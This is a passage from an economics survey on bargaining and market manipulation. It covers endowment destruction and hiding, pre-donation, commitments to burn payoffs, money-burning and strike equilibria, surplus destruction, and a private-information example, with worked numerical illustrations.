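Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, works through the same case at one tenth of the size, with a utility function from a textbook by Campbell:

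$$f(x,y)=\begin{cases}x+8y & \text{if } y\le \tfrac23x\\[2pt] \tfrac{19}{5}(x+y) & \text{if } y\ge \tfrac23x\end{cases}$$

At full size, destroying half the stock raises A's utility from 20 to 38 and lowers B's from 80 to 38. If A could hide the 10 units and use them after trading, its utility would be 55.

The example depends on price-taking. A's original 20 units are worth 20 to A without trade, so the first market gives all the gains from trade to B. If the agents instead bargained over all the goods, and each kept its own goods if the talks failed, the result would be different. With this utility function, they could divide a total payoff of 100 in any proportion, and the disagreement payoffs would be 20 for A and 38 for B. All three bargaining rules would split the gain of 42 equally, which gives (41, 59). If A destroyed half its stock before bargaining, the total would drop to 76 and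 A's disagreement payoff to 10. A would then end up with 24 instead of 41. Destroying any other amount would also leave A worse off.

The market result does not require unusual preferences, though. Lahiri gives a second example with one good and money, which we can illustrate with numbers. Two firms value their first two units at 5 each and every further unit at 1. A owns six units and B owns none. The competitive price is 1, and each firm uses three units. A gets 11 from the units it uses and 3 from sales, a total of 14. If A destroys three units, the price rises to 5. A can then use two units and sell one, for a total of 15, while B's surplus falls from 8 to 0. This is the familiar case of a dominant seller restricting supply.

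### Hiding goods is harder to prevent than destroying them

An agent that wants to reduce the visible supply would rather hide goods than destroy them. According to Lahiri, Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1979 that any efficient rule for exchanging goods that leaves nobody worse off than before trading can be manipulated in some economy, both by destroying goods and by withholding them. In *Manipulation via Withholding*, Yi (1991) credits Postlewaite with the case in which the agent later recovers everything it withheld, and William Thomson with the case in which it recovers only part. Yi then shows that efficiency alone is enough for both results. This makes sense because a rule that lets some agents lose by trading gives them even more reason to hide their goods.

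Destruction is the extreme case in which the agent recovers nothing, and some efficient rules never reward it. Lahiri considers a rule that gives one agent all the gains from trade and pays everyone else what their own goods are worth to them. Under this rule, an agent can't gain by destroying its goods but can gain by hiding them. Suppose B owns two units, the first worth 1 to B and the second 0.5, and A values every unit at 2. A takes both units and pays B 1.5. If B hides one unit, A pays 1 for the visible unit, and B later uses the hidden one, which is worth 1 because it is then B's only unit. B's total rises to 2. If B had destroyed the unit, it would have received only 1.

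The same gap between hiding goods and destroying them appears when goods are indivisible. In *Manipulation via Endowments in Exchange Markets with Indivisible Goods*, Atlamaz and Klaus (2003) prove that no efficient rule is immune to hiding. But for two traders with sufficiently simple preferences, they find efficient rules that are immune to destruction and leave neither trader worse off. Designing a mechanism is therefore easier if the designer can check what the agents own and only has to prevent destruction.

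Agents can also hold goods back without wasting any of them. In an example from Thomson (2012), *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, three agents trade two goods at competitive prices, and the first two together end up with 120 units of one good and 280 of the other. If the second agent stays out of the market and combines its goods with the first agent's afterwards, the two have 157.5 and 285. Fujinaka and Wakayama (2025), in *Endowment manipulations involving population variations in object exchange problems*, apply this idea to kidney exchange, where a hospital could keep a patient and donor out of the central pool and later arrange a swap with a pair that the pool has matched. They prove that no rule prevents all such withdrawals while leaving nobody worse off than with their original object. But some rules prevent withdrawals that make both parties to the later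 swap strictly better off.

### Giving payoff away in advance

An agent can also commit before the talks to give some of its payoff to the other side. Sertel (1992), in *The Nash bargaining solution manipulated by pre-donations is Talmudic*, introduced this idea, called pre-donation. Saglam (2022), in *Two-Player Bargaining Problems with Unilateral Pre-donation*, defines it as a commitment to hand over a fixed fraction θ of whatever payoff the agent gets. If B makes the commitment, every feasible point changes as follows:

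$$(u_A,\,u_B)\ \longrightarrow\ (u_A+\theta u_B,\ (1-\theta)u_B)$$

The agents then bargain over the comprehensive hull of the new points.

In Sertel's setting, two parties have equal claims to an indivisible piece of property. Suppose A and B both claim a block of computing time worth 4 to A and 10 to B, and they can settle only by lottery. The Nash solution is a coin toss, with expected payoffs of (2, 5). If B commits to give A 20% of its payoff, the payoffs when B gets the block change from (0, 10) to (2, 8). If p is the probability that B gets the block, the expected payoffs are now (4 − 2p, 8p). Their product is largest at p = 1, so B gets the block for certain. B's payoff rises from 5 to 8, while A's stays at 2.

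This is also the best commitment B can make. *Nash Bargaining Solution Under Predonation* (Akyol, 2008) reports that, for problems with a straight frontier, the optimal pre-donation leaves the weaker party with its original Nash payoff and gives the stronger party all the improvement. This matches a Talmudic division, which explains Sertel's title. In such a division, if one person claims 4 of 10 units and another claims all 10, the first concedes 6, and they split the disputed 4 equally.

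Burning the same 20% would have reduced B's payoff from 5 to 4. It would have multiplied all of B's payoffs by 0.8, and the Nash solution does not depend on the units of payoff, so the agents would still have tossed a coin. Pre-donation helps B because the donated payoff goes to A, which makes A more willing to let B have the block.

B does better by fixing a payment of 2 in advance than by negotiating payments during the talks, provided that A can't ask for more later. If payments were negotiable during the talks, the agents could divide the full 10 in any proportion, and the Nash solution would give 5 to each.

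Under other rules, A may gain too. With the same 20% pledge, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (2, 5) to about (2.67, 5.33). Under the egalitarian rule, each agent gets about 2.86 without a pledge. B's best pledge by Saglam's formula is to give away half, and both agents then get 5. Saglam proves that such pledges can help both sides under the egalitarian rule and its weighted versions if the frontier has a suitable slope. The donor gains in all these cases without destroying anything, so they are evidence for the value of commitment and transfers, but not of disposal.

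### A promise to burn small shares

Burning a fixed percentage does nothing for B because it lowers good and bad outcomes alike. A promise to burn only bad outcomes is different. Suppose A and B are splitting a surplus of 1, and A commits in advance to burn its whole share if that share is below 0.6. If A's share is s, the payoffs are

$$(u_A,u_B)=\begin{cases}(s,\ 1-s) & \text{if } s\ge 0.6\\ (0,\ 1-s) & \text{if } s<0.6\end{cases}$$

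If the agents can't use lotteries, the Nash solution is (0.6, 0.4), since any smaller share for A gives a product of zero and any larger share gives a product below 0.24. A gains 0.1 from the promise without ever burning anything.

When A threatened to delete credits it already owned, B could ignore the threat. Here, B still needs A's consent to the split. A has no reason to accept a share that it will have to destroy, so B can't count on A agreeing to less than 0.6.

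The argument may prove too much, because by the same reasoning a promise to burn anything below 0.99 would give (0.99, 0.01), which a real counterpart might well refuse. A's promise to burn anything below 0.6 also backfires if an arbitrator insists on equal payoffs, since the only equal point left is (0, 0), or (0.4, 0.4) if A may take 0.6 and discard a third of it.

Lotteries undo the promise. The agents can agree that A will get nothing with probability 1/6 and a share of 0.6 with probability 5/6. Their expected payoffs are then

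$$\tfrac16\,(0,\,1)+\tfrac56\,(0.6,\,0.4)=(0.5,\,0.5)$$

A never receives a share between 0 and 0.6, so it never has anything to burn. Similar lotteries reach every other point on the original frontier, and the Nash solution returns to (0.5, 0.5).

Suppose B also promises to burn any share below 0.6. No split gives both agents 0.6, so without lotteries at least one of them always gets nothing. Every agreement has a Nash product of zero, so maximizing the product doesn't single out an agreement. With lotteries, the agents can toss a coin for the whole surplus. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and nothing is burned, so each agent's expected payoff is 0.5.

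A could close this loophole by promising to burn whatever it receives unless its *expected* share under the agreement is at least 0.6. The lottery above gives A an expected share of 0.5, so A would have to burn its 0.6 even if it won. Lotteries no longer help B, and the Nash solution is (0.6, 0.4) again. The feasible set is now not convex even with lotteries, because changing a lottery's odds can change what A does with the prize. If both agents make this promise, no agreement gives both a positive payoff, with or without lotteries.

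| Promise to burn | Nash solution without lotteries | Nash solution with lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A burns actual shares below 0.6 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Both burn actual shares below 0.6 | No agreement benefits both | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A burns if its expected share is below 0.6 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Both burn if their expected shares are below 0.6 | No agreement benefits both | No agreement benefits both |

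A promise about expected shares is harder to enforce. Someone who sees only that A received 0.6 can't tell whether A should burn it, because that depends on the odds in the agreement. A would also have to destroy a good result because of a bad result that didn't happen.

The table assumes that each agent values a gamble at its average share. If A is risk-averse, lotteries undo only part of the simpler promise's effect. Suppose A's payoff from a share s is √s, like the candidate country's payoff in Kıbrıs's tariff example. Without a promise, the Nash solution gives A one third of the surplus. If A promises to burn any share below 0.6 and the agents can use lotteries, the Nash solution is again a 5/6 chance of 0.6. A values this gamble as much as a certain share of about 0.42, so it still gains from the promise, while B's expected share falls from two thirds to one half. The promise helps A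 because it removes the moderate shares that a cautious agent would otherwise settle for, and B has to compensate A for the risk.

### Making the promise binding

Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. One of his examples is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money, Schelling writes, "if his eyes are bloodshot". The threat is mostly against the man himself, and it works only if the householder would hate to see it carried out and believes the man might do it.

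Schelling's house buyer is closer to the promise to burn. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but he wants to pay only $16,000. He likes the house because it is near his business, so he could lower its value to him to $16,000 by moving the business. That would convince the seller that he won't pay more, but he would gain nothing, because he would lose in value what he saved on the price. Moving the business is unconditional disposal, like B burning 20% of every payoff.

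Instead, the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $18,000, he would now lose $3,000 on the purchase, so the seller can believe his refusal. At $16,000, the bet costs him nothing. Schelling adds that the seller might still refuse out of spite.

The bet's weakness is that the third party receives the forfeit if the buyer pays it. The seller can therefore offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing from the bet. Schelling therefore distinguishes a "transfer cost" from a "real cost", and notes that if everyone involved can join the talks, the range of possible outcomes is the same as before. Burning has an advantage here because nobody receives what A destroys, so there is no recipient for B to buy out. But B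 could still try to persuade A, or whoever enforces the promise, to call it off, and B has little reason to concede if A can cancel the promise at will.

The schemes also differ in what the agent gives up. A weakened its position by turning down its rival offer, because it could no longer walk away with 0.2. Schelling's buyer can still walk away but gives up the ability to concede. Schelling's advice to burn bridges applies only to options to concede.

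If both sides can bind themselves completely and each knows what the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins. Schelling then supposes that they bargain by letter, and that each letter binds its writer as soon as it is signed. Both may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. This is the same deadlock as when A and B both promise to burn shares below 0.6. A party that can't be reached can have an advantage here, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter it. A principal can produce a similar effect by giving its agent instructions that are hard to change, though two principals who write such instructions may also coordinate them.

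Most real commitments are less absolute, since a negotiator can usually back down if it accepts some loss. Dutta (2023) models this case in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. Two players each demand a share of a surplus of 1. If their demands add up to more than 1, each can stick to its demand or accept what the other has left for it. A player who accepts also suffers an additional loss, which grows with the size of its concession. If both stick, they try again in the next period, and the delay reduces both players' payoffs.

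Suppose both players demand 0.6, so that one of them would have to give up 0.2 to reach agreement. If the penalty for backing down equals the amount conceded, the player who backs down gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the penalty is twice that amount, that player gets nothing. When one player demands more, the other loses more by conceding and so is more likely to hold to its own demand. This limits greed in a way that the promise to burn anything below 0.99 did not.

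In Dutta's equilibria, nobody ever incurs the cost of backing down, because a player who expected to concede would do better to ask for less from the start. If the players also rule out plans that they would both want to renegotiate, they agree immediately. As concession costs become very high, only one division remains. It is a weighted egalitarian solution, in which the players' gains have a fixed ratio that depends on their patience and on how quickly their concession costs rise. If payoffs equal shares, the players are equally patient, and A's costs rise twice as fast as B's, A gets two thirds.

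Dutta contrasts this with Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model of commitment, which uses alternating offers and leads to a weighted Nash solution instead. In both models, a commitment can change the division without anyone incurring the penalty. But a different rule describes the result in each, so the value of such a commitment depends on how the agents exchange offers.

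## Burning money and destroying the surplus between offers

An agent that hasn't bound itself in advance will carry out a threat only if it gains by doing so at that point. It rarely gains in a single round of bargaining, which is why A's threat to delete its own credits failed, but it may gain over many rounds because the agreement the agents reach later can depend on whether it carried out the threat.

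### Rubinstein's division

Most work on this question builds on a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two agents take turns proposing how to split a surplus. If the responder accepts, the talks end. If it refuses, one period passes and it makes the next proposal. There is no last round, and neither agent can destroy anything. The agents want to agree soon because each period of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

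Suppose the surplus is 100, δ is 0.9 and A proposes first. Write x for the share that a proposer gets. If B refuses A's offer, B becomes the proposer and gets x one period later, which is worth 0.9x now. A therefore offers B exactly 0.9x, so x = 100 − 0.9x. A gets 52.6 and B gets 47.4. For a surplus of 1, the shares are

$$\text{proposer: }\frac{1}{1+\delta},\qquad \text{responder: }\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}$$

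As offers become more frequent, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches equality.

This calculation assumes that every proposer gets the same share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave a short proof in 1984 that this must be so in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans that are best responses to each other at every stage, including stages the agents never reach. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium and m the least. A responder accepts anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. It refuses anything below δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Subtracting gives

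$$M-m\le\delta\,(M-m)$$

Since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal.

Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, explain why past behaviour has so little influence here. Acceptance ends the game, so nobody can punish a responder for accepting, and the responder therefore accepts any offer that is at least as good as refusing. Even if the agents kept a full record of how they had treated each other, the split would still be 52.6 to 47.4.

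### Burning the other side's money

Suppose A can now delete 5 from an account of B's, unrelated to the surplus, whenever B refuses an offer from A. Each deletion reduces A's own payoff by 1.

Avery and Zemsky (1994), in *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining*, give a general treatment of models with what economists call "money burning". According to Manzini's *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, one or both players in these models can impose a side cost on the opponent without damaging what they are bargaining over. This report classes that as destructive power rather than own-payoff disposal, because the opponent bears the cost.

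Rubinstein's division is still an equilibrium. If B expects A never to delete anything, and a deletion would not change B's mind, A has no reason to accept the loss from one.

There is also a threat equilibrium, in which A deletes 5 every time B refuses its offer. Let x now be A's share when A proposes. When B proposes, A can wait one period and get x, so B has to offer 0.9x and keeps 100 − 0.9x. If B refuses A's offer, it loses 5 and gets this amount a period later. A therefore offers B just enough to make it accept:

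$$100-x=0.9\,(100-0.9x)-5$$

This gives A 78.9 and B 21.1. For a surplus of 1 and damage c, A's share is

$$x=\frac{1}{1+\delta}+\frac{c}{1-\delta^2}$$

Damage of 5 moves the division by more than 26, because B would face the same loss again every second period for as long as it held out.

A must also be willing to pay for the deletion. Suppose B has just refused. If A deletes the money, the threat equilibrium continues and B's next offer gives A 71.1, which is worth 63.9 now, or 62.9 after the cost of deletion. If A leaves the money alone, B concludes that the threat was empty, and both agents follow Rubinstein's division from then on. B's next offer then gives A 47.4, which is worth 42.6 now. A therefore deletes the money. B can predict this, so it accepts 21.1 in the first period and loses nothing from its account.

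The switch between equilibria makes the threat credible, and it would do so even if burning were very expensive. A would pay up to 21.3 to destroy 5 of B's money. If k is A's cost, the condition is

$$k\le\frac{\delta^2}{1-\delta^2}\,c$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so a patient enough A would pay any fixed cost.

A can use the threat only to deter B from refusing an offer. If A refuses B's offer and then deletes B's money, A makes the next proposal anyway, and B's past loss doesn't affect what B will accept.

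Any share for A between 52.6 and 78.9 is also an equilibrium outcome. In each of these equilibria, the agents expect a particular split, and if one of them proposes something else, they switch to whichever of the two extreme equilibria is worse for that agent. If B can also delete 5 of A's money at a cost of 1, the range for A's share widens to 28.9 to 78.9. The theory then predicts very little about the division and doesn't predict which agent gains from the power to burn.

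Several equilibria also make waste possible. Suppose again that only A can burn money. A demands everything, B refuses, and A deletes 5 of B's money. B then demands everything, and A refuses. In the third period they agree on 67 for A and 33 for B. Valued at the start, this outcome is worth 53.3 to A and 21.7 to B, so the agents lose a quarter of the surplus.

Neither agent can gain by making a serious offer earlier. If A made one in the first period, the agents would switch to Rubinstein's division and A would get 52.6. If B made one in the second period, they would switch to the threat equilibrium and B would get 28.9 as proposer, which is less than the 29.7 it gets by waiting.

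### Strikes

Strikes were the first application of this idea. Hans Haller and Steinar Holden published a short model of wage bargaining in 1990, and Fernandez and Glazer developed a similar one in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (1989). In both models, a union that refuses a wage offer can either keep working under the old contract while talks continue or strike for that period.

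Busch and Wen's model covers this case and gives a formula for the equilibrium split. Suppose a firm earns 100 in each period that its employees work, and the old contract gives the union 40 of that. A new agreement will fix the division permanently. The discount factor is 0.9, the union proposes first, and all payoffs are averages per period.

If the union never strikes, the wage stays at 40, since the firm loses nothing by refusing a raise. If the union strikes whenever the firm refuses its proposal, but keeps working whenever the union refuses the firm's, it gets 71.6. The strike is again credible because the union would get less by working. After a refusal, striking brings it nothing for one period and then 68.4 per period, an average of 61.6. If it keeps working, the firm stops believing it will strike, and the wage stays at 40.

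How much the union gets depends heavily on which refusals lead to a strike. If it struck after every refusal, including its own, it would get only 52.6, as in Rubinstein's division. It would then lose its old wage by refusing the firm's offers, so the firm could offer less.

Fernandez and Glazer show that strikes can last several periods before an agreement, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. Economists had usually explained such waste by private information. Fernandez and Glazer add that strikes can take up real time, and suggest that the model also applies to tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars.

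Busch and Wen prove that patient enough players can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in which each gets more than in its own worst equilibrium. With very frequent offers, the union gets 40 in its worst equilibrium and the firm gets 30 in its own. A strike can therefore use up almost 30% of the total value, which at a discount rate of 5% a year allows it to last about seven years. The model allows a strike this long but does not predict one, which makes it hard to test against the strikes that do occur.

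### Destroying the surplus itself

A could delete money from B's account without reducing what A hoped to get, because the account was separate from the surplus. A threat to destroy the surplus is harder to believe, because carrying it out would also reduce what the threatening agent could get.

Manzini studies a union that can destroy part of the firm's profits each time the firm refuses its offer. The damage is permanent. In the main worked case, each act of destruction leaves a fraction α of what was there before. Rubinstein's division is an equilibrium again, and so is a "harming" equilibrium with these shares:

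$$\text{union: }\frac{1-\alpha\delta}{1-\alpha\delta^2},\qquad \text{firm: }\frac{\alpha\delta(1-\delta)}{1-\alpha\delta^2}$$

These are the shares that Rubinstein's model would give if the firm's discount factor were αδ instead of δ. In effect, the threat makes the firm more impatient. The two sides agree at once and the union destroys nothing.

The threat is credible only if

$$\alpha\ge\frac{1}{\delta(1+\delta)}$$

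With a discount factor of 0.9, the union can credibly threaten to destroy at most about 41.5% of the remaining profits at a time. If it threatens to destroy that much, it gets 90% of the profits. If the discount factor is below about 0.62, no such threat is credible.

Surprisingly, the union's share approaches 100% as δ approaches 1, however small the damage. The table gives the union's percentage share for several discount factors. In the third column, the union destroys 5% of the remaining profits after each refusal, as in Manzini's model. In the last column, which seems more realistic, the union can destroy profits only at a fixed speed, so it can do less damage when rounds are shorter. The speed is set so that the two columns agree at δ = 0.9.

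| Discount factor | No destruction | 5% after each refusal | Damage limited by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| 0.8 | 55.6 | 61.2 | 66.3 |
| 0.9 | 52.6 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| 0.999 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 59.8 |

The third column falls and then rises because more patience weakens the first proposer, as in Rubinstein's model, but also makes the firm care more about future damage. The union's near-total share at the bottom of that column depends on its being able to destroy 5% of the profits between two offers, however short the gap. If the length of the gap limits the damage, the union keeps an advantage of about 10 points over an equal split.

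Manzini describes both equilibria as "Markov", meaning that the players' behaviour depends only on how much of the surplus is left. But the proof that the threat is credible seems to need more than that, because it assumes that the players switch to Rubinstein's division if the union destroys nothing, even though the surplus is the same size as before. If behaviour depended only on that size, a union that spared the profits would get the same fraction of a larger total. With δ at 0.9 and damage of 5%, it would get 56.6 in the next period by sparing the profits and 53.8 by damaging them, so it would never carry out the threat. With the switch, it would get only 47.4 by sparing them, so the harming equilibrium is still subgame-perfect, but it relies on the same punishment for an empty threat as the money-burning case.

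Busch, Shi and Wen (1998), in *Bargaining with surplus destruction*, also give one player the power to destroy. As Manzini describes their model, that player can make the surplus shrink faster. They find equilibria with delay, actual destruction, or both, under complete information. Delay in real time remains possible even as the time between offers approaches zero. Manzini's model also has equilibria in which agreement is delayed by any given number of periods, if the players are patient enough. Both sides demand everything, and the union destroys nothing, until the period in which they agree.

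#### Destruction aimed at the other side's best outcomes

Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, reach a much sharper result with a model in which both players can destroy possible payoffs. At every move, a player chooses a piece of the feasible set to delete, up to a small maximum area, and proposes one of the remaining points. The disagreement point stays fixed.

Their example is again a union and a firm, but the two now bargain over working hours as well as wages. Each can hurt the other without hurting itself. The union can neglect the machinery, which removes the agreements with long hours that the firm likes best. The firm can switch to a technology that produces nothing below a minimum number of hours, which removes the union's favourite agreements.

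Working backwards gives the outcome. If the players kept deleting each other's favourite agreements, they would eventually be left with a rectangle, one corner of which gives both players the most they can still get, so they would have nothing left to dispute. Both can foresee this corner, which was on the efficient frontier from the start, so the first player proposes it immediately and the second accepts. The first player may make one small deletion along with the offer, but this doesn't affect the agreed point.

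When the deletions are small, the outcome is the point on the frontier where a line from the disagreement point divides the feasible set into two equal areas. For the 12 cloud credits that A and B divided at the start, the feasible set has an area of 162. The equal-area point is (13.5, 7.5), where A takes 4.5 credits and B takes 7.5. This differs from the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions.

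If the players have unequal power, the ratio of the two areas equals the ratio of their powers. If A can delete twice as much per move as B, the outcome moves to (18, 6), which is also the Nash solution here. If B can delete twice as much as A, it moves to (9, 9), which is also the egalitarian solution. An observer who saw only the final payoffs of (9, 9) could wrongly conclude that the players were committed to equality.

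The discount factor hardly matters in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. A player only has to prefer getting the same payoff sooner, and more frequent offers do not create delay. The power to destroy leads to only one outcome in this model but many equilibria in Manzini's, because the models differ in who loses from the last act of destruction. Manzini's union would gain nothing by destroying shared profits for the last time, so it needs an endless series of threats. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the last deletion removes only agreements that favour the opponent, so a player gains by making it even if nothing follows.

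#### Waste without switching between equilibria

*Rent-seeking and surplus destruction in unanimity bargaining* (Britz, 2018) models talks in which the proposer chooses how long they will stop if someone refuses. A longer stop weakens the other players but also reduces the surplus left to divide. In the stationary equilibria Britz studies, where players do not change their behaviour in response to the past, the proposer still destroys some of the surplus because this increases its own share of the rest.

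A simplified version with two agents and invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the shortest stop gives a discount factor of 0.9. The proposer can choose a longer stop with a lower discount factor d, but this reduces the surplus from 100 to

$$100\,[\,1-(0.9-d)^2\,]$$

If the responder refuses, the next proposer faces the same choice with a fresh surplus of 100. Each proposer then chooses a discount factor of about 0.62. The surplus falls to 91.9, of which the proposer gets 56.9 and the responder 35.0. Compared with Rubinstein's division, the proposer gains 4.3 and the responder loses 12.4.

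Faster communication would not remove this waste. Even if the shortest stop were negligible, a proposer with the same kind of cost would choose a longer one and destroy about 7% of the surplus. The agents in this example agree immediately, so an observer would see the loss but no delay. *Destroying Surplus and Buying Time in Unanimity Bargaining* (Britz, 2016) studies a related model and finds that as the number of players grows, the inefficient equilibria become more wasteful and efficient equilibria exist under fewer conditions.

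### How fragile are the threats?

Suppose B's account holds only 100 and B can't refill it, so A can delete 5 at most 20 times. The 20th deletion would cost A 1 and leave it with no further threat. Since Rubinstein's division would follow in any case, A wouldn't make that deletion. B would therefore ignore the threat after 19 deletions, so the 19th would gain A nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deletion, so the threat equilibrium no longer exists.

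Manzini finds the same problem when the union destroys a fixed amount of profit each time. Destroying a constant percentage avoids it because some profit always remains. An agent's threat may therefore depend on whether both sides think there will be another chance to use it, even if that chance is 20 refusals away and neither expects to get there.

Repeated interaction alone is not enough to create several equilibria. Busch and Wen show this with two versions of a prisoner's dilemma that the players face after each refused offer. In both versions, each player gets 0.4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. In the first version, a player who defects alone gets 0.6 and the other player gets −0.2. In the second, these payoffs are 0.9 and −1.1.

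Patient players have several equilibria in the version with the milder payoffs and only one in the harsher version. For player 2 to get more while the talks continue, player 1 must cooperate even though it would do better to defect, and player 2 must compensate player 1 in its next offer. In the milder version, player 2 gains 0.6 and has to give back 0.2. In the harsher version, it would gain 0.9 but have to give back 1.1. If the players met forever with no chance of a final agreement, the usual results on repeated games would allow cooperation in both versions, but the chance to settle removes the distant future in which cooperation would be rewarded.

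The choice between equilibria is a bigger weakness. In the money-burning example, the model doesn't determine whether B should expect Rubinstein's division or the threat equilibrium. A could announce that it will delete the money, but it would make the same announcement if it were bluffing. If A could bind itself before the talks to delete 5 after every refusal, only the threat equilibrium would remain. Busch and Wen prove that any fixed sequence of payoffs during disagreement gives a unique division, as long as the total payoff from agreement is never lower than from disagreement. Without such a commitment, A needs B to expect the same equilibrium it does.

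The threat also looks weaker if the agents can talk again after a refusal. Both would then prefer to skip the deletion and continue as if A had made it, which would save A 1 and B 5. But if they always did this, B would have nothing to fear from refusing, and A would lose its advantage. Game theorists sometimes exclude plans that both players would later want to renegotiate. Rubinstein's division passes this test because it involves no waste at any stage.

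All these models also assume that each side knows what the other can destroy and how patient it is. Dasgupta and Maskin expect that if the players in their model knew each other's destructive abilities only imperfectly, talks would not ordinarily end in the first round, and some destruction would occur. They suggest that strikes may be partly a way for each side to learn what the other can do. This might also explain long disputes better than models in which waiting is the only threat, because offers can follow each other within minutes, while destruction often takes time.

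### When the loss falls only on oneself

Suppose A can delete 5 from its own account instead of B's. This is own-payoff disposal in the strict sense, and it has no effect in Rubinstein's model.

This follows from Busch and Wen's formula for the division, in which a player's payoff during a period of disagreement affects the split only if that player has just refused an offer. If B refuses and A then deletes its own money, B is no worse off for having refused, so A can't offer B any less. If A deletes its own money after refusing an offer from B, A loses more by refusing, so B would offer A less if it could count on this. But B can't count on it, because A can keep its money and will.

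Switching between equilibria doesn't help either, because there is no other equilibrium to switch to. A can always protect its payoff by not burning, and B's payoff during disagreement is the same whatever A does. Shaked and Sutton's argument therefore still applies, and A gets 52.6 for any cost of burning and any number of rounds. This result is stronger than the failure of A's threat to delete its credits, since A now has unlimited opportunities to build a reputation for carrying out its threats.

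In the wage example, each period of striking costs the union 40 and the firm 60, but only the firm's loss raises the wage. The union bears its own loss only because it has to strike to hurt the firm. Because strikers visibly suffer, it can look as if their own loss raises the wage too. If the firm could hire replacements at the old wage who did the same work, the strike would still cost the union 40, but the firm would lose nothing and the wage would stay at 40.

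An agent can gain from the power to destroy its own property if someone else has a claim on that property. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a 1977 model by Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, in which a majority votes on taxes and subsidies, and individuals or groups can destroy their own endowments to protect themselves from the majority. If the majority plans to tax away half of someone's goods and the owner destroys them, the majority and the owner lose equal amounts.

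## Discarding payoff when one agent has private information

In Rubinstein's model, A gains nothing from being able to burn its own money, partly because B already knows everything relevant about A. This ability can change the outcome if B doesn't know what a deal is worth to A or can't predict what A will do next.

### Types, mechanisms and the incentive to lie

Suppose A and B can buy a shared dataset that costs 2. It is worth 2 to B's firm. To A's firm, it is worth 2 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise. A knows its firm's value, but B knows only the probabilities. Game theorists call the two possibilities A's types, here H for high and L for low. The agents can drop the purchase, have A pay or have B pay, and they can choose among these options by lottery. If the talks fail, both get 0.

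| Decision | Payoffs (A, B) if A is type L | Payoffs (A, B) if A is type H |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A pays | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| B pays | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

The payoffs come from an example by Salamanca Lugo, whose *An Egalitarian Value for Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* uses the same payoffs, multiplied by five, in a story about financing a joint project.

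B can't check A's type, so an agreement can depend only on what A reports. A mechanism is a rule that assigns a decision, or a lottery over decisions, to each possible report. It is incentive compatible if neither type can gain by claiming to be the other. By Roger Myerson's revelation principle, anything the agents could achieve through a more elaborate exchange of messages, they could also achieve through an incentive compatible mechanism in which A only reports its type, so modellers can restrict attention to these mechanisms.

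A payoff combination now has three entries, (U_H, U_L, U_B). U_H and U_L are the payoffs A expects if it is type H or type L, and U_B is the payoff B expects without knowing A's type. If A could prove its type, (1, 1, 0) would be feasible, with B paying for certain if A was type L and half the time if A was type H. Without proof, type H would claim to be type L and double its payoff.

This problem affects every agreement. Let b_H and b_L be the probabilities that B pays after each report, and let a_L be the probability that A pays after reporting L. Type H gets 2b_H by telling the truth and 2b_L by lying, so b_H must be at least b_L. Therefore

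$$U_L=b_L-a_L\;\le\; b_L\;\le\; b_H=\tfrac12U_H$$

The agents can reach (2, 1, 0) by having B pay every time, but they can't reach (1, 1, 0) because type H always gets at least twice as much as type L. The feasible set is therefore not comprehensive, even though the agents can drop the purchase or delete the dataset whenever they like. Disposable goods guaranteed a comprehensive set when the agents had full information, but they don't when one agent has private information.

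### An option that deters only the wrong type

Salamanca Lugo applies an equality criterion from Geoffroy de Clippel. An agreement must be incentive efficient, meaning that no other incentive-compatible mechanism would be better for every type of every agent. All types of all agents must also expect the same gain. No agreement for the dataset meets both requirements, because U_H and U_L can be equal only at zero.

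For such cases, *Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, 2010) uses a rule like Imai's but compares the expected payoffs of all types. Under this rule, B pays for the dataset with probability 9/14, whatever A reports. When B doesn't pay, A pays if it reported H, and the agents drop the purchase if it reported L. The payoffs (U_H, U_L, U_B) are about (1.29, 0.64, 0.64).

Dropping the purchase is wasteful, since the dataset is worth 3 to the two firms together even if A is type L. But if type L had to pay when the purchase would have been dropped, B would have to pay more often in the other cases to make up for it, and type H would then claim to be type L.

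Salamanca Lugo adds one decision, in which B pays and A discards its whole gain of 2 if it is type H, but nothing if it is type L. The seller might offer late delivery, for example, which makes the data useless to a type H firm with a deadline but costs a type L firm nothing. The agents can now use this mechanism:

| A's report | Decision |
|---|---|
| H | B pays with probability 0.475, A pays with probability 0.525 |
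| L | B pays for late delivery with probability 0.975, A pays for normal delivery with probability 0.025 |

Type H expects 2 × 0.475 = 0.95, and type L expects 0.975 − 0.025 = 0.95. B expects

$$0.9\,(2\times0.525)+0.1\,(2\times0.025)=0.95$$

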